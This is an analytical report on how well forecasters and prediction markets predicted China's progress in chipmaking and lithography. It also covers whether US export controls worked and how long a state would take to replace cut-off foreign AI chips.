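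The probability of 2 nm rose while that of 5 nm fell, which is odd. Any factory that reaches 2 nm also meets the 5 nm condition, so dividing the two forecasts gives the chance that China reaches 2 nm if it reaches at least 5 nm. That chance rose from 29% (28.3 ÷ 98) to 52% (44 ÷ 85). Nothing in the N+3 teardowns supports such a rise. Forecasters may have decided that progress depends entirely on EUV, so that China either gets stuck near 7 nm or moves through several nodes quickly. Only 49 people had answered by June 2026, so a few optimistic newcomers could also have caused the change.

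### A short title and a long one

Metaculus' *Will a Chinese-made ArFi lithography machine be used in volume production anywhere* (2023) covers the period before 2028. "ArFi" means argon fluoride immersion, the technical name for immersion DUV. In October 2024, the 19 people then forecasting gave it a 68% chance. The forecast was 70% in August 2025 and 80% in September, the month the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's machine.

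In June 2026 Metaculus showed 37% for "Chinese ArFi machine used at scale by 2026?", which appears to be a short title for the same question but gives a different deadline. Anyone who read only the short title had good reason to give a much lower probability, so the drop of 43 percentage points may not reflect a change of mind about Chinese lithography.

A month later, news came that Aishengna had started production. Tom's Hardware reported that its first machines were going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT for trials on production lines, not yet for volume output. But Aishengna plans 20 more for 2027, and the full question doesn't specify a node, so using one of them to make undemanding chips might satisfy it. The 37% forecast now looks low for the full question and far too high for the short one.

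### What counts as a Chinese EUV machine

The Metaculus crowd is much more optimistic about China's EUV prospects than the other forecasters. It gives an 87% chance of volume production before 2033, which is hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's base rates or UBS's forecast, since both imply the late 2030s at the earliest. If the Shenzhen project makes its first working chips in 2030, China would have at most three years to reach volume production, whereas ASML's EUV machines took 13 years to reach production use after the first ones were installed at customers.

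The crowd may know something the others don't, but AI Futures Project notes that forecasts on these platforms come without detailed reasoning, so outsiders can't check whether it does. A forecast of 87% will score 0.03 if China meets the deadline and 2 × 0.87² = 1.51 if it doesn't, which is three times as bad as the score for a 50% forecast.

A similar Metaculus question, *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* (2023), stood at 85% in September 2025. A slightly later copy of DerMannOhneEigenschaften's question shows 80%, along with 90% for a Chinese factory using EUV in volume production. The 80% and 90% figures can both be reasonable, because Huawei could use its own machine without ever selling one.

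Metaculus' *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023) has been open since March 2023. In August 2025 the median estimate was 25 November 2027, with a one-in-four chance that it would happen by mid-September 2025. Later that month the median was 15 April 2028, although only one more person had joined, bringing the total to 28. With so few forecasters, the median is not reliable to within half a year. By June 2026 it had moved earlier, to May 2027.

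The crowd that expected Chinese EUV in 2027 seems to disagree with the AI Futures Project by a decade or more, but much of the gap may come from how the question defines success. The crowd was forecasting the date of a "fully functional EUV lithography machine", and the AI Futures Project points out that a single prototype might qualify many years before there are machines fit for commercial production.

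On the loosest reading of "fully functional", China had met the condition before the August 2025 forecasts. The Shenzhen team had finished its prototype early that year, and Reuters' sources described the machine as operational, according to TrendForce (2026). If the phrase means making a working chip, the date moves to about 2030, and if it means making chips commercially, the date is years after that.

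*Will China have a commercial, domestically-built EUV machine*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, used a stricter definition that counted only machines capable of mass-producing chips. In January 2025, bettors gave such a machine a 10% chance of existing by the end of 2026. The Metaculus estimates of August 2025 imply a 25% to 50% chance for the same deadline. With under a month left, the Manifold bettors look right, and would score 0.02 if no such machine appears.

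### RAND's crowd and its expert panel

In October 2024, RAND asked crowd forecasters two questions about lithography that set a minimum speed for each machine. Ying Yi Dang, a technology fellow at RAND, told the RAND Forecasting Initiative that the team would compare the forecasters' answers with those of RAND's own analysts.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) required a Chinese organization to produce, by the start of 2026, immersion machines that process at least 140 wafers an hour. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) required at least 90 wafers an hour, by the start of 2030. RAND set these speeds at about half those of ASML's latest models and excluded machines used only for research, prototype development or demonstrations. When the questions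 closed at the end of November 2024, the crowd put the probability at 37% for the DUV machine and 45% for the EUV machine.

Both forecasts had risen quickly. In early November, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024) showed 25% for DUV and 32% for EUV. One participant gave EUV only 5%. RAND had announced that it wouldn't score the answers, so participants had less reason than usual to be careful.

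China almost certainly missed the DUV deadline. At the end of 2025 SMIC was still testing Yuliangsheng's machine, and no one has published a speed for any Chinese immersion machine since then. If that counts as a "no", the crowd's final forecast scores 2 × 0.37² = 0.27, better than the 0.50 for a coin flip. Its forecast in early November would have scored 0.13, so the crowd became less accurate over time. This time it leaned towards overestimating China, although it still thought China was more likely to miss the deadline than meet it.

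The RAND crowd and the Metaculus crowd were probably closer on DUV than their numbers suggest. Suppose the chance of success is the same every month. A 37% chance over the 13 months to January 2026 then becomes

1 − 0.63^(37/13) ≈ 73%

over the 37 months to January 2028. Metaculus had 68% for that later date in October 2024. The assumption is crude, because an engineering project is more likely to succeed after years of work than in its first months, and Metaculus required a machine in volume use. But most of the gap between 37% and 68% could come from the deadlines alone.

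RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*, published in May 2026, compares the crowd's forecasts with those of a Delphi panel, a group of experts who give estimates, discuss them and then revise them over several rounds. The panel was slightly more accurate, according to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly (2026), and stressed how little time China had. The two groups named similar factors. RAND recommended collecting more data and training forecasters.

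The panel's advantage is weak evidence for the Delphi method. Only the DUV deadline had passed, so any advantage measured against real events comes from a single question. The group more pessimistic about Chinese technology was bound to do better on that question, even if it was always pessimistic. Distinguishing skill from pessimism would take many more questions, including some that resolved "yes" because China made progress.

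RAND's criteria were much clearer than "fully functional" or the "competitive" industry in CSET's expert survey, but they set a minimum speed without a standard for overlay, and they didn't rule out foreign parts. A fast machine that aligned its exposures too poorly for 7 nm chips might therefore have counted, while a slower machine that aligned them well would not have, even if SMIC was using it to make AI chips.

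Dang described the goal behind the questions as China making enough of its own equipment to meet all its needs for advanced AI chips. One qualifying machine model would be a small part of that. RAND's question didn't set a minimum number of machines, but on Patel and colleagues' assumptions about 7 nm production, China would need about 60 running non-stop at RAND's minimum speed to reach its target for advanced wafers.

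## Whether the forecasts erred in one direction

Forecasters may have erred in both directions, expecting China's first samples and products too late but volume production, competitive chips and Chinese-made tools too soon. That would explain why Huawei's Mate 60 Pro led many people to think experts had underestimated China, while SMEE's missing lithography machine suggested they had overestimated it.

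The table compares the main forecasts from 2019 to 2024 with events up to early December 2026. Errors are in years, and are positive if China reached a milestone sooner than predicted. Where a slash separates two results, the first applies if SMIC's N+3 process counts as 5 nm, and the second if it doesn't.

| Forecaster and date | Claim | Condition | Milestone | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
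| SMIC, early 2020 | Limited N+1 production in late 2020 | None | Working sample | Working chip in October 2020 | 0 |
| CnTechPost, June 2020 | SMEE delivers a 28 nm machine in 2021 or 2022 | None | Product | No factory had deployed it by August 2026 | −4 to −5 and growing |
| Lee, April 2023 | 5 nm unlikely for five years | None | Product | N+3 phones on sale in November 2025 | +2.4 or more / none yet |
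| Maire, 2023 | 5 nm in about 2025 | SMIC keeps up its pace | Product | Same | 0 / −1 and growing |
| Hutcheson, 2023 | 5 nm in about the third quarter of 2025 | None | Product | Same | −0.2 / −1.2 and growing |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2023 | "True" 5 nm in 2025 or 2026 | Rules stay the same (they tightened) | Product | No SMIC process dense enough yet | Untested |
| Gao and Wu's sources, November 2024 | Huawei at 7 nm until at least 2026 | None | Product | N+3 phones on sale in November 2025 | +0.1 / 0 |
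| Shilov, 2020 | N+1 in high volume in 2021 or 2022 | Trial runs in late 2020 (met) | Volume | Volume from 2023, on N+2 | −1 to −2 |
| Khan and Flynn, 2020 | Nothing past 7 nm without EUV | EUV ban (met) | Volume | N+3 is SMIC's best process | Right so far if N+3 is 7 nm |
| Schleich and Reinsch, September 2023 | New chip may reach few Huawei phones | None | Volume | Over 100 million Kirin products by October 2026 | Too pessimistic, no date |
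| Hogan, December 2023 | Mass production at 7 nm unlikely | None | Volume | SMIC mass-produces 7 nm chips | Too pessimistic, no date |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2023 | 30,000 7 nm wafers a month by about early 2025 | Rules stay the same (they tightened) | Volume | Estimates conflict | Can't be scored |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2023 | A100-class AI chips within two years | Rules stay the same (they tightened) | Volume | Early 2026 | About −0.5, under tighter rules |
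| Financial Times sources, February 2024 | 5 nm phone chips as early as 2024 | None | Volume | N+3 in late 2025 | −1 / −2 and growing |
| Khan, December 2019 | No competitive lithography industry within ten years | None | Competitive | ASML has about 99% of the immersion market | None yet |
| Gullett and Bleykhman, 2020 | China unlikely to lead in AI chips by 2030 | None | Competitive | Huawei is years behind Nvidia | None yet |
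| ChinaTalk, September 2023 | Chinese AI chips trail in capability and scale | None | Competitive | Huawei makes under 4% of Nvidia's computing power | Right, no date |
| Khan, December 2019 | 90 nm at best on Chinese equipment | Full allied equipment ban (not adopted) | Volume | SMIC kept buying | Untested |
| RAND's crowd, November 2024 | 37% chance of a fast Chinese immersion machine by 2026 | None | Product | Almost certainly none | Brier score 0.27 |
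| Semiconductor Industry Association and BCG, May 2024 | China has 2% of capacity below 10 nm in 2032 | None | Volume | Date still ahead | Not yet testable |
| Fouquet, December 2024 | China 10 to 15 years behind | EUV ban (met) | Not stated | No node named | Not yet testable |

Nine of these forecasts have an error that can be measured in years. The median error is −0.2 years if N+3 counts as 5 nm and −1.1 years if it doesn't, so the typical dated forecast was slightly too optimistic about China.

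The hypothesis that forecasts erred in one direction has the least support in predictions of when first products would appear. Only Lee's prediction was clearly too late, and only if N+3 is a 5 nm process. The Mate 60 Pro didn't arrive earlier than any well-known forecast, because hardly anyone outside SMIC had predicted the year it would reach 7 nm. People did underestimate SMIC, but the evidence comes from their reactions to the phone and the decision to set the 2022 equipment threshold at a level SMIC had already passed, rather than from dated forecasts.

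The record on volume production is split. All three forecasts with measurable errors were too early, as the hypothesis predicts. But Schleich, Reinsch and Hogan doubted that SMIC could make 7 nm chips in quantity, and it did. Hogan added that it would be "far more alarming" if SMIC were pursuing 5 nm. Within two months, the Financial Times reported that SMIC was preparing production lines for 5 nm chips.

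Forecasts about competitive chips don't fit a pattern of error in one direction, since the analysts who made them were pessimistic about China's progress and have been right so far. Chinese planners were more optimistic. Their 2015 industrial plan aimed for 40% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2020 and 70% by 2025, though governments often set targets they don't expect to meet. *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?*, published in August 2024 by the Washington think tank ITIF, forecast about 30% by the end of 2025.

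Chinese-made lithography machines fit the hypothesis best. SMEE missed its dates by years, and the rumours of EUV production in 2025 were wrong too.

The lean towards optimism also comes from measuring errors in years, which requires a forecast that names a date. People who expect something to happen tend to name one, while people who doubt it tend to say "unlikely", so the measure mostly covers optimistic forecasts. If Hogan had written "not before 2027", the error would have been about +3, and the median would have moved up.

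### Why the forecasters were wrong

The main explanation is that the controls were loose and came late, which left SMIC free to buy what it needed to make 7 nm chips. The historian Chris Miller wrote in AI Frontiers in 2025 that enforcement had been much less effective than most observers expected.

Some of this was foreseeable, because the three governments had different laws and different companies to protect. American Affairs' *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls* explains that Japan and the Netherlands resisted two central American rules that did not fit easily into their export laws. One is based on what a Chinese factory makes, and the other restricts what a country's own citizens may do there. The US also dropped a plan to put the memory maker CXMT on its Entity List in 2024, probably in part because CXMT was an important customer for Japanese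 toolmakers.

The loose controls that brought chips sooner than the pessimists expected also left SMEE without serious customers, which helps explain why Chinese tools came later than the optimists expected.

SMIC's 7 nm chips came as a shock because forecasters neglected known engineering. TSMC had already reached 7 nm without EUV, and according to Nystedt (2025), Burn Lin was saying as early as 2021 that SMIC could even reach 5 nm with its existing machines. A crude base rate would also have given a good forecast. eeNews Europe reports TechInsights' estimate that TSMC took three years to get from 16 nm to 7 nm, and that Samsung took five years from 14 nm. SMIC introduced 14 nm in 2019, so at the same pace it would have reached 7 nm between 2022 and 2024. It was selling 7 nm chips by 2022 and making them in volume from 2023.

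Forecasters who understood the engineering still made other mistakes. Patel and colleagues, for example, understood multipatterning better than almost anyone but gave too little weight to the supply of memory for AI chips.

Many people also confuse a first sample with volume production. In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* described a plan to build about five machines that year. ASML's shares fell more than 7% the next trading day, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'*, although ASML was shipping far more machines than the Chinese plan called for and intended to raise its immersion capacity by 30% in 2027. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, more soberly called the same news a move towards "limited commercial deployment".

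Sceptics can make the reverse mistake of concluding that, because a sample doesn't prove volume production, volume production won't follow. In March 2026 TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* judged that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre chips, because a new process without EUV would yield too few large dies. Epoch AI believes that Huawei's Ascend 950, which went into mass production that same quarter, is an N+3 chip with unusually small dies. If so, TechInsights was right about large dies but didn't anticipate that Huawei would use small ones. It did allow that China might carry on without commercial success, so it may have meant only that the chips wouldn't make money.

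Forecasters' interests are the weakest general explanation for the errors. Some errors do match those interests. SMEE and its backers gained from announcing breakthroughs, and US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs the controls, gave the lowest estimate of Huawei's chip output. But it is often unclear which forecast would serve a forecaster's interests. A company that wants to keep selling to China can say either that China is too far behind to worry about or that it is so capable that restrictions are pointless. By late summer 2024 American toolmakers were complaining that the controls had given Chinese innovation a "massive boost", according to American Affairs, while ASML's chief executive put China 10 to 15 years behind. Hogan, who worked at a research institute rather than a chip company, was also wrong about volume production.

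### Nine errors from five events

The nine measured errors come from only five events: the first N+1 chip, SMIC's 7 nm volume production, the launch of N+3, Huawei's 950PR, and SMEE's failure to put its machine into a factory. Five of the nine depend only on when SMIC launched N+3, so a launch one year later would have changed all five.

The forecasts aren't a random sample either. People remember striking predictions, especially those that failed, and journalists collect them during disputes. A correct forecast given to clients in 2020, that SMIC would probably have 7 nm chips in about three years, is now hard to find. Many of the surviving forecasts are vague enough that another reasonable reading would change the score.

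Secrecy affects the recorded outcomes as well as the forecasts. American Affairs reports that in May 2024 China's semiconductor industry association warned insiders against giving technical information to the media and outside consultants. China's supercomputing centres had already stopped announcing new systems after the US restricted exports to them in 2015. Outsiders can only score a milestone by the date they learn of it or a date they infer later. SMIC may have been selling its bitcoin-mining chip for a year before TechInsights found one. A late discovery makes forecasters look more optimistic than they were, so secrecy could account for some of the negative errors. The problem is small for phones, which teardown firms buy within days, and much bigger for machines inside a factory.

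### China's lag in years

Another way to judge China's progress is to ask how long ago the world leader was where China is now. This requires no forecast, but the answer depends on what one compares. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compares AI chips, while others compare manufacturing processes or the whole industry.

| Estimate | Years behind | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
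| TechInsights, 2023 | 4 | SMIC's manufacturing process |
| Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, January 2024 | About 10 | The whole chip industry |
| ITIF, August 2024 | About 5 | High-volume production of advanced logic chips |
| Teardown reports cited in American Affairs, 2024 | 3 | SMIC against TSMC |
| TechInsights, 2026 | 6 | SMIC's N+3 process |
| Somala and Bye, September 2026 | About 4 | Huawei's AI chips against Nvidia's |

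American Affairs warns that the three-year figure can mislead. It is the smallest of the estimated gaps, and a teardown shows what SMIC can make but not how cheaply or in what volume. ITIF thought Gelsinger's ten-year estimate was about twice the real gap, at least for designing and making the most advanced logic chips. It reported that China might be five generations behind in equipment, so the gap for the whole industry should be larger.

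In an interview that ITIF quotes, Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights said Chinese chipmakers had been two generations behind ten years earlier and five years earlier, and were "still two generations behind". Used as a forecasting rule, this would have been more accurate than most of the experts' forecasts. Under the rule, Chinese chipmakers would reach 7 nm when TSMC reached 3 nm, and 5 nm when TSMC reached 2 nm. TSMC reached 3 nm in late 2022, less than a year before the Mate 60 Pro. It was making 2 nm chips by mid-2026, while SMIC had only N+3, so on the strict definition of 5 nm the gap has grown to three generations.

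Hutcheson now makes much the same point in years. He mocks excited coverage of N+3 by noting that TechInsights had SMIC four years behind in 2023 and has it six years behind now. TechInsights competes for teardown customers with SemiAnalysis, which published the N+3 measurements behind much of that coverage, so he isn't a neutral judge. But a rough calculation supports him:

- SMIC introduced 14 nm in 2019. On TechInsights' timings, TSMC had the equivalent in about 2015, so the lag was four years.
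- SMIC reached volume production at 7 nm in 2023, five years after TSMC.
- N+3 arrived in 2025. Its density is almost halfway between TSMC's processes of 2018 and 2020, which puts it at about 2019, a lag of six years.

Measured by first products instead of volume, SMIC's lag at 7 nm was only three or four years, because it was selling its bitcoin chip by 2021 or 2022. SMIC had caught up slightly in what it could make, which helps explain why CSIS could write in 2023 that the gap had shrunk despite the controls, even though SMIC had fallen further behind in volume production.

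SMIC's lag behind TSMC may well keep growing. SMIC took a little over two years to go from N+2 to N+3, and Ahmad and Wagner expect it to take longer to go from N+3 to a process as dense as TSMC's first 5 nm process. SMIC would then reach that density in 2028 at the earliest, eight years after TSMC.

How much a lag in years matters also depends on how fast the industry is growing. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei is about four years behind Nvidia in total computing power produced, and that Nvidia's total is 25 times Huawei's. The two figures are consistent if Nvidia's output has grown about 2.2 times a year, since 2.2⁴ is roughly 25. In a slow-growing industry, a four-year lag would be a much smaller handicap.

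### Did the controls fail?

A missed forecast can't settle this, because it compares what happened with what someone expected. The effect of the controls is a different quantity:

delay = date China reached the milestone − date it would have reached it without controls.

Suppose a forecaster predicted that China would reach a technical milestone in 2030, but China reached it in 2025 and would have reached it in 2022 without controls. The forecast was five years too late, yet the controls still delayed China by three years. A forecast of delay can also prove correct even if controls didn't cause the delay. SMEE was missing its targets long before 2019, so its later delays are poor evidence that controls work.

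The answer also depends on what the controls were meant to achieve. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* lists preventing China from making its own high-end chips among the goals, and by that standard the controls fail if China makes even one good AI chip. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* quotes Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, asking in 2022 for "as large a lead as possible". China reaching a given capability by any particular date would not show that this goal had been missed. Another possible goal was to hold back Chinese AI models, and Miller concluded in AI Frontiers that the controls had not seriously slowed them.

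The case that the controls backfired starts with Huawei. Before 2020 it was a leading customer of TSMC and had little need for SMIC. After losing TSMC, it set up a precision manufacturing company, invested in chip factories and recruited teams of equipment engineers, according to American Affairs. The flash-memory maker YMTC once bought about half its equipment from American suppliers and is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools, TrendForce reports. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* puts China's self-sufficiency in AI chips at under 10% in 2020 and 41% in 2025, a faster rise than most people had expected. By April 2026 Nvidia had sold no H200s in China, because Beijing was telling companies not to buy them. Its willingness to forgo better chips to support Chinese suppliers clearly shows that it is serious about replacing imports.

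The 41% domestic share is weaker evidence than it looks, because a ban on foreign chips raises that share even if domestic output stays flat. Many of the "domestic" chips of 2025 were also Huawei packages containing dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. FDD (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank that favours the controls, notes that Beijing had been funding its chip industry heavily since 2014. So the controls didn't start the drive for self-sufficiency, but they could still have sped it up, and the change at Huawei is hard to explain otherwise.

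Miller makes the strongest case that the controls slowed China greatly. Without American pressure, SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably bought many more, with Beijing paying for the expansion. Miller thinks SMIC would then have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, behind only TSMC. Western rivals would have invested less because they expected SMIC to push prices down. CXMT could also have used better tools to make high-bandwidth memory.

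Miller is probably right about the direction, but putting SMIC in second place is a bold claim. Samsung and Intel have EUV machines and have still struggled to keep up with TSMC. SMIC would also have needed a demanding customer. Huawei was the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process, according to Ahmad and Wagner. Without controls, Huawei would probably have stayed with TSMC. Miller's scenario is most plausible if SMIC gets EUV machines while Huawei is still cut off from TSMC, which means removing one control and keeping another.

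The two cases are therefore easier to reconcile than their supporters suggest. Cutting Huawei off from TSMC gave Chinese factories and toolmakers a rich customer that could not buy elsewhere, but denying them equipment limited what they could make for it. Together, the controls have set SMIC back about two years in manufacturing technology if its lag would otherwise have stayed at four years, as it was in 2019, and by more if Chinese subsidies would have narrowed that lag.

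## Estimating how fast a state could replace foreign AI chips

Most of the forecasts predicted when China would reach a certain process node. Anyone planning to rely on a cut-off needs to know the rebuild time, which is how long a state would take to replace its foreign chips after losing them. China's record since 2020 provides a few measurements of it.

### Years from cut-off to replacement

TSMC stopped delivering chips to Huawei in mid-September 2020, and Huawei put the Mate 60 Pro, which has a processor made by SMIC, on sale on 29 August 2023. Huawei therefore took just under three years to replace a Taiwanese-made phone processor with a Chinese-made one, although the old chip was 5 nm and the new one 7 nm. SMIC also had a head start, since it was already working on N+2, the process used for the new chip, in early 2020.

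The wait hurt Huawei's revenue, which fell by 28.5% between 2020 and 2021, according to CSIS. The company spun off most of its consumer phone business as Honor and sold its Intel-based server business, which let it save stockpiled chips for network equipment and premium phones.

The interval is harder to measure for AI accelerators. Reports once said that SMIC made Huawei's Ascend 910B, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*, but TechInsights traced a 910B to TSMC in 2024. SMIC may have made other 910Bs, so we can't use the chip's release to date China's first domestically made accelerator.

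The Ascend 950PR is a better marker of domestic production. Huawei launched it on 20 March 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM*. It is a new design with smaller dies, so it can't use the nearly 3 million dies that Huawei got from TSMC for the 910B and 910C. This doesn't prove that SMIC makes it, because SemiAnalysis believed in 2025 that Huawei was getting server processors and network chips from TSMC through shell companies.

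| Loss | Date | Replacement | Date | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC as maker of Huawei's phone chips | September 2020 | SMIC's chip in the Mate 60 Pro | August 2023 | 3.0 |
| TSMC as maker of Huawei's AI chips | September 2020 | Ascend 950PR on sale | March 2026 | 5.5 |
| The same | September 2020 | Ascend 950PR in the hundreds of thousands | During 2026 | About 6 |
| Foreign foundries for powerful AI chips | October 2022 | MetaX's C600 in mass production | May 2026 | 3.6 |
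| Foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | December 2024 | Other memory, probably Chinese, in the 950PR | March 2026 | 1.2 |

MetaX's interval is shorter than Huawei's partly because SMIC was already selling 7 nm chips when MetaX's interval began. Huawei's 5.5 years may also be too long by half a year or more. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, though many of the dies would go unused until memory was available.

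Huawei also had less reason to hurry because it still had TSMC dies to use. SMIC gave the Ascend chips only a small part of its capacity because phone chips were better business. A government that prioritized AI chips might replace foreign ones in less than 5.5 years if it had SMIC's advantages. SMIC kept its imported machines, and CSIS's industry sources said it kept getting technical advice from non-American foreigners after October 2022.

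A stockpile can cover part of the rebuild time. Huawei had reportedly used up its suitable phone processors by the third quarter of 2022, so it was short of them for about one of the three years. It did better with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because foreign stock lasted into 2026, by which time Chinese suppliers were starting to deliver. According to SemiAnalysis, Samsung alone sent 7 million stacks of HBM to China in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the US restrictions. A cut-off announced a month ahead may thus have little effect for a year or more.

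### Rebuild time is not the lag

People often quote China's lag behind the leader as if it were the rebuild time. The two are related as follows:

rebuild time = lag − age of the technology at the cut-off

SMIC reached 7 nm five years after TSMC. The technology was two years old when Huawei lost access to it in 2020, so the rebuild time was three years.

The same lag can therefore lead to very different rebuild times, depending on which chips are good enough. Suppose a state trails Nvidia by four years and loses access at the end of 2026. It needs almost no time if chips like the H100 of 2022 are good enough, because it is about to make them anyway, but about three years if it needs chips like the B300 of 2025. These estimates assume that the cut-off doesn't lengthen the lag, which is optimistic if the state also loses access to tools.

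### Four stages, and which can overlap

The first stage, producing a working chip, took SMIC about a year on machines it already had. SMIC introduced its 14 nm process in 2019, and a customer had a working chip made on the N+1 process in October 2020.

SMIC took much longer to reach acceptable yield. Nearly three more years passed before it could supply a phone processor in volume, and large AI dies are even harder to make. Designers can shorten this stage by using smaller dies. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes combining smaller dies with advanced packaging as a way to reach reasonable yields and large volumes.

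Scaling up chip production requires building factories. A study of 635 factory projects from 1990 to 2020, cited in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, found that they took 1.6 to 2.2 years on average from construction to production, depending on the region. Huawei started building before yields were good. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024.

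The last stage, replacing foreign tools as they wear out, is the slowest. Chinese factories bought 35% of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. The share for lithography was 18%, and most of those machines were for older chips and packaging.

A state can start work on factories, memory, packaging and domestic tools on the first day. But engineers can't improve the yield of a process that doesn't work yet, and large-scale output has to wait until yield improves, unless the state accepts throwing most of its chips away. Extra money does little to speed up each round of learning. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the AI chip that uses it.

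Domestic tools also depend on foreign ones for testing. A new lithography machine is easiest to test on a production line where everything else already works. If the foreign machines on that line fail first, engineers have to fix the process and the new machine at the same time. The AI Futures Project leaves open whether China can develop the parts of a lithography machine in parallel. If some parts have to be developed before others, a bigger budget won't help much.

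The estimate is then

rebuild time = longest parallel task + time to ramp up output

where "first working chip, then acceptable yield" counts as one task.

### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are invented but informed by the record. The state has a 14 nm foundry when it loses its foreign AI chips, and it wants to make 7 nm-class accelerators in volume and keep doing so.

| Stage, in years | Fast | Middle | Slow |
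|---|---|---|---|
| First working chip | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Acceptable yield on AI dies | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| New factory | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Memory | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Domestic tools good enough for 7 nm | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Ramp-up on imported tools | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Ramp-up on domestic tools | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the state keeps its imported tools and can have them serviced, it doesn't have to wait for domestic ones. The process itself is then the longest task, and the middle estimate is 1.5 + 2 + 1.5 = 5 years. The fast estimate is 3 years and the slow estimate is 8.

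If the state loses access to foreign tools and servicing, developing domestic tools is the slowest step. The middle estimate is then 8 + 2 = 10 years, with a range of 6 to 16. The eight years for tools is slightly shorter than forecasts based on ASML's history imply for China. The old machines would keep producing some chips in the meantime, but the state could not sustain their output.

We can treat the fast total as the time by which the state has a 10% chance of having finished, and the slow total as the time by which it has a 90% chance. This is reasonable if delays at different stages tend to occur together, for example because the same inexperienced engineers work on all of them. We then fit a lognormal curve, which allows for long delays, to estimate the chance of having finished after a given number of years. The last row combines the two scenarios, with a 70% weight on the state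 keeping the tools and 30% on losing them.

| Years after the cut-off | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps tools | 9% | 28% | 50% | 68% | 89% | 96% | 99% | >99% |
| Loses tools and servicing | <1% | 1% | 4% | 9% | 28% | 50% | 68% | 86% |
| Weighted 70/30 | 6% | 20% | 36% | 50% | 71% | 82% | 90% | 96% |

The median is six years, and the 10th to 90th percentile range is just over three years to twelve. If losing the tools is as likely as keeping them, the median rises to about seven years and the 90th percentile to about fourteen.

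The most ambitious on-chip controls would take 5.5 to 8 years to develop and deploy, according to estimates that Ansari cites. If that work began on the day of the cut-off, the state in the example would have a 44% chance of rebuilding within 5.5 years and a 71% chance within 8 years. Its chances of rebuilding before the controls were deployed would be lower if governments developed them before any cut-off, and higher if the state had been preparing for one.

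### Why not just shorten every estimate?

SMIC's success in making the Mate 60 Pro's chip with ASML's machines does not suggest that China can build such machines twice as fast as analysts estimated. Yet a forecaster could naturally have responded to the phone by halving analysts' time estimates. In the example, halving them would put the chance of rebuilding within six years at 90%, and would raise the chance for a state that had lost its tools from 9% to 68%.

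Past errors also went in different directions, so it makes more sense to adjust each stage separately than to apply a single correction. Forecasters can estimate the time to a first chip made with imported tools from the time other foundries took, which would have worked well for SMIC at 7 nm. Promised dates for domestic tools have been far too early.

The record gives a stronger reason to widen the range than to move its middle. The measured errors run from more than two years too late to about five years too early, even though most of the forecasts looked only a few years ahead. These errors also come from just five events in one country. A range of three to twelve years is wide, but forecasters haven't shown enough accuracy to justify a much narrower one.

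### How much computing power is enough

The example also doesn't define "in volume", and the estimate depends heavily on that definition. OpenAI trained GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023, on about 25,000 AI chips, according to Grunewald and Phenicie. Even with a poor process, at 0.5 defects per cm², one wafer would provide enough Ascend 950s to match about four H100s. Matching 25,000 H100s would take about 6,500 wafers, which a factory making 10,000 a month could produce in less than a month. A state that wanted only that many chips could stop improving its process soon after its first working chip and accept terrible yields. In the example, reaching that point would take two or three years instead of five.

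To match the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia is expected to ship in 2026, China would need about 190,000 wafers a month at 0.26 defects per cm², nearly twice its reported target for all its advanced chips. That would require many more lithography machines than China can spare, so even if it kept its imported machines, it would have to wait for domestically made ones.

Memory also limits output. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 with Chinese HBM alone. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030. Counting from September 2020, China's rebuild time is thus at most five and a half years for a cluster like GPT-4's. It is about ten years for 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year if all goes well, and probably longer for Nvidia's 2026 output.

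The requirement also changes after the cut-off. Ansari points out that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, so a fixed goal gets easier to reach. But if a state wants to keep up with the best foreign AI developers, its goal gets harder each year.

### States other than China

Few states could match Huawei's three-year timeline. SMIC was founded in 2000 and took 19 years to reach 14 nm, using imported tools and engineers trained at foreign chipmakers. The Chinese government spent more than $100 billion on the industry. Huawei alone could sell tens of millions of phones at home, and China also had large packaging companies with decades of experience. Even so, Tom's Hardware reported that in March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of several leading Chinese chip companies called China's chip toolmaking industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

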